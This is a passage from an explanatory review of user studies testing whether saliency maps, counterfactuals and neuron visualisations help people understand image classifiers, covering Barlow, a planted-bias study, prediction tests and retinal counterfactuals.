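The perturbed pictures helped in about half of the answers, and the heatmaps helped in three quarters. More than 800 of the 1,200 neurons had average ratings above 3 for both ease of description and confidence.

However, people can find a neuron easy to describe and still describe it incorrectly. The workers also wrote descriptions, and Singla and colleagues scored how similar these were in meaning, with 1 for identical. They list five neurons that workers found easy and five that workers found difficult, and the longer descriptions have an average similarity of 0.42 in both groups. Workers described one of the "easy" neurons, from the class "scuba diver", as "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". Ten neurons are too few to establish how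 ease and agreement are related across all 1,200, but they are a reason not to rely on ease ratings alone.

The listed descriptions of one of the difficult neurons, from the class "white shark", include "structure", "high contrast lines" and "triangle". The neuron may well respond to cages, but none of the listed descriptions mentions them. People who had not seen the training photographs could apparently see the lines without knowing what they belonged to.

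Singla and colleagues also had 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft use Barlow for an hour each. The practitioners examined two groups of photographs and tried to work out why a robust ResNet-50 made mistakes on them. All 14 could describe the relevant neurons in at least one group, and ten could do so in both. The other four struggled with neurons that mixed several things, such as sky and wires, or could not see how a neuron's response related to a picture's appearance. These results are less impressive because the researchers had picked the first group for neurons that the crowd found easy.

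The practitioners did suspect some faults in the classifier. One thought that a neuron important for "seat belt" was really detecting hair, and another that the classifier recognised water jugs well only in professional photographs or against a clean background. They most often proposed collecting more varied training pictures. But the study had no comparison group working without Barlow, and nobody checked whether the suspected causes were real or the proposed remedies would work. The study therefore shows that Barlow's pictures give practitioners ideas, but not that the pictures help them find more faults.

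### Looking for a planted bias

A stricter test needs faults that the experimenters already know about and a comparison group that looks for them without the explanation. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues ran such a test with 240 people in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022). They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the kind of animal, so that a classifier could pick up these biases.

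The researchers controlled the pictures, so they could change one attribute at a time and measure what the classifier had learned. Its answer flipped in 41.7% of cases when they changed the legs, 7.1% when they changed the colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for background. Changing the colour or shape shifted the answer in a predictable direction, but changing the background did not.

Participants then judged which attributes mattered to the classifier. One group saw counterfactuals, another saw pictures illustrating concepts that an algorithm had found inside the network, and a third saw only a grid of ordinary examples sorted by the classifier's scores. Each group saw the same number of pictures. Overall, participants who saw counterfactuals did about as well as those who saw the grid, although they identified some attributes more accurately. Participants who saw the concept pictures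 did worse than those who saw the grid.

The counterfactuals came from an invertible network, a classifier that can run backwards to turn altered internal features into a picture. It needs neither adversarial training nor a separate image generator, so the result does not carry over directly to robust classifiers. Still, a counterfactual method should at least beat sorting a few dozen photographs by the classifier's score, which takes almost no effort. The watermark and cage discoveries were not compared with this baseline, so a developer might also have found those faults by looking through the classifier's mistakes.

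In their pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues also noticed that people called a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so helping people see a bias may not lead them to reject the classifier.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers on new pictures. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people for a test based on this idea. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers on seven new pictures without maps. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps unrelated to the classifier.

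In the first of three tasks, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background. The second task involved two families of leaves that most people cannot tell apart. The third involved kit foxes and red foxes, and its classifier was wrong on half of the pictures shown. The table gives the accuracy of people's predictions in the last round, where guessing would give 50%.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
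|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves, where a coarse blob is enough to show that the classifier is using the snow. For the leaves, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which all give pixel-level detail, were significantly better than no explanation. None of the maps helped significantly with the foxes.

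Colin and colleagues also measured each map's complexity by how well it compressed as an image file. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but the results for leaves were inconclusive, so the study gives little support to the idea that sparser explanations are generally more useful. How much detail people need seems to depend on what they have to find.

Colin and colleagues' explanation for the foxes is that a saliency map shows where to look but not what matters there. When an ear is highlighted, a viewer still can't tell whether the classifier responds to its length, colour or shape. The maps were least useful in the tasks where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike, which supports this explanation, though three tasks are few for such a pattern. A counterfactual could show which feature matters, for example by lengthening the ears until the classifier's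 answer changes, but they did not test this.

#### A test with a robust network

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, included a robust network but studied its individual units rather than its classifications. Each unit detects some pattern across the image. Participants saw two photographs and chose the one they thought activated the unit more strongly. To help them, the screen also showed nine pictures that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either photographs or synthetic pictures that an optimiser had made from noise.

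The synthetic pictures helped significantly more for a robust ResNet-50 than for a standard one. This is direct evidence that adversarial training makes optimised pictures more informative about a network, as well as clearer. But ordinary photographs helped far more than synthetic pictures, even for the robust network.

With ordinary photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time across the study's nine networks. However, the test photographs were chosen because they activated the unit most or least. For two networks without adversarial training, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic pictures it was close to chance. People had learned what kind of picture activated the unit most strongly but could say little about its response to others. A counterfactual optimised for very high confidence may have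 the same weakness, since it shows what would raise the classifier's confidence to near certainty, not how ordinary evidence affects its output.

#### Judging whether an answer is right

People often need to decide whether to accept a classifier's answer. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested 320 members of the public on this decision. Everyone saw a photograph, a standard ResNet-34's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. The test pictures included ordinary photographs and adversarial examples.

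| Shown with the answer and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, which marks the pixels that best support the answer | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM did no better than a heatmap that contained no information about the classifier. The scores were also low. Two thirds of the answers in the picture set were wrong, so if each person saw a typical mixture, rejecting every answer would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dog breeds.

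Heatmaps look more useful when the results are weighted to match the ordinary ImageNet test set. The classifier alone was right 80.8% of the time, using a confidence threshold for accepting its answers. People who saw its confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and adding a heatmap raised this to as much as 88.8%. But on ordinary dog photographs, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. On adversarial dog photographs, showing people heatmaps or similar photographs tended to make them accept wrong answers. Most people cannot check a dog's breed, so an explanation may only make the answer look better supported.

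Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw similar photographs scored 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM scored 68.0%. With so few people, this only tentatively suggests that the weak results are not due simply to a lack of technical knowledge.

Nguyen and colleagues had also planned to test plain gradients and integrated gradients, but dropped them after a pilot because the maps were too noisy. A robust network's gradient maps are cleaner and might have stayed in the study, but we don't know whether they would have improved anyone's decisions.

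None of these studies compares how well dense and sparse perturbations help people find a classifier's faults or predict its answers. The preference for l1.5 over l2 is therefore based only on how the pictures look and where the changes fall.

### Clinicians and retinal photographs

Retinal photographs are a promising case because the viewers are experts who know what each disease looks like. But the specialists in the study by Ilanchezian and colleagues judged only the pictures, and did not predict the classifier's answers or identify its mistakes. The researchers propose using the pictures to teach patients and train clinicians.

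A picture for teaching people about a disease should show the disease correctly, whatever the classifier has learned, but one for checking the classifier should also show its errors. Ilanchezian and colleagues mention that an earlier pixel-based method made diseased eyes "healthy" by covering lesions with unnatural blood vessels. They regard this as a failure of realism, which it is if the picture is for a patient, but it may also reveal that the classifier labels an eye healthy when something merely hides the lesions. A diffusion model that replaces the lesions with normal retina gives a better-looking picture but could hide this weakness.

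A clinician who sees a realistic lesion appear in a counterfactual may also conclude that the classifier relies on lesions much as a doctor does. That conclusion should be tested separately, for example by comparing how well clinicians predict the classifier's errors on new photographs with and without seeing the counterfactuals.

### From the robust classifier to the one in use

Organisations usually deploy standard classifiers because robust ones are less accurate. The watermark case is the best evidence that an explanation of a robust classifier can also apply to a standard one. But the robust and standard ResNet-50s were trained on the same photographs, so they had the same opportunity to learn the association. The size of the effect also differed, with the watermark lowering overall accuracy by 13.7 points in the standard network, 7.1 in the robust one and only 2.5 in NS-EfficientNet-B7.

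Barlow gives broader but less direct evidence. Singla and colleagues used neurons of the robust network to sort photographs that a standard ResNet-50 had classified. The standard network made many more mistakes when certain features were weak or absent:

| Class | Feature, as named from the pictures | Error rate, all photographs | Error rate, feature weak or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | Buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% |
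| Monastery | Greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% |
| Hog | Pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% |
| Tiger cat | Close-up of the face | 49.7% | 87.5% |

These are correlations, so a monastery without greenery may be harder to recognise for some other reason, such as an unusual camera angle. Singla and colleagues therefore say that when the features come from a different classifier than the one being studied, they may describe the photographs and not anything the studied classifier uses internally.

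The robust network's neurons also explained its own mistakes better than they explained the standard network's. Singla and colleagues counted the classes in which Barlow's main group of photographs had an error rate at least ten percentage points above average and contained at least a fifth of all mistakes. With one split per tree and photographs sorted by true class, 97.7% of classes had such a group for the robust network and 59.6% for the standard one. With photographs sorted by predicted class, the figures were 78.7% and 21.1%. The gap shrank with deeper trees, and for true classes it disappeared, with both networks at about 90%. A robust network's neurons can therefore describe much of what goes wrong in a standard network, but this can take more features.

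Ilanchezian and colleagues used cone projection on retinal photographs to combine readable features with a standard classifier's accuracy. This does not solve the problem, because the visible features can come almost entirely from the robust classifier.

A robust classifier's counterfactual is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about what the standard classifier has learned. To test it, a developer can add the suspected feature to new photographs or remove it, as Boreiko and colleagues did with the watermark, and see how the standard classifier's answers change. This approach can find only faults that both classifiers share. The robust classifier's counterfactuals would not show the faint patterns that a standard classifier may depend on, so finding no suspicious features in them is little assurance that the standard classifier is sound.
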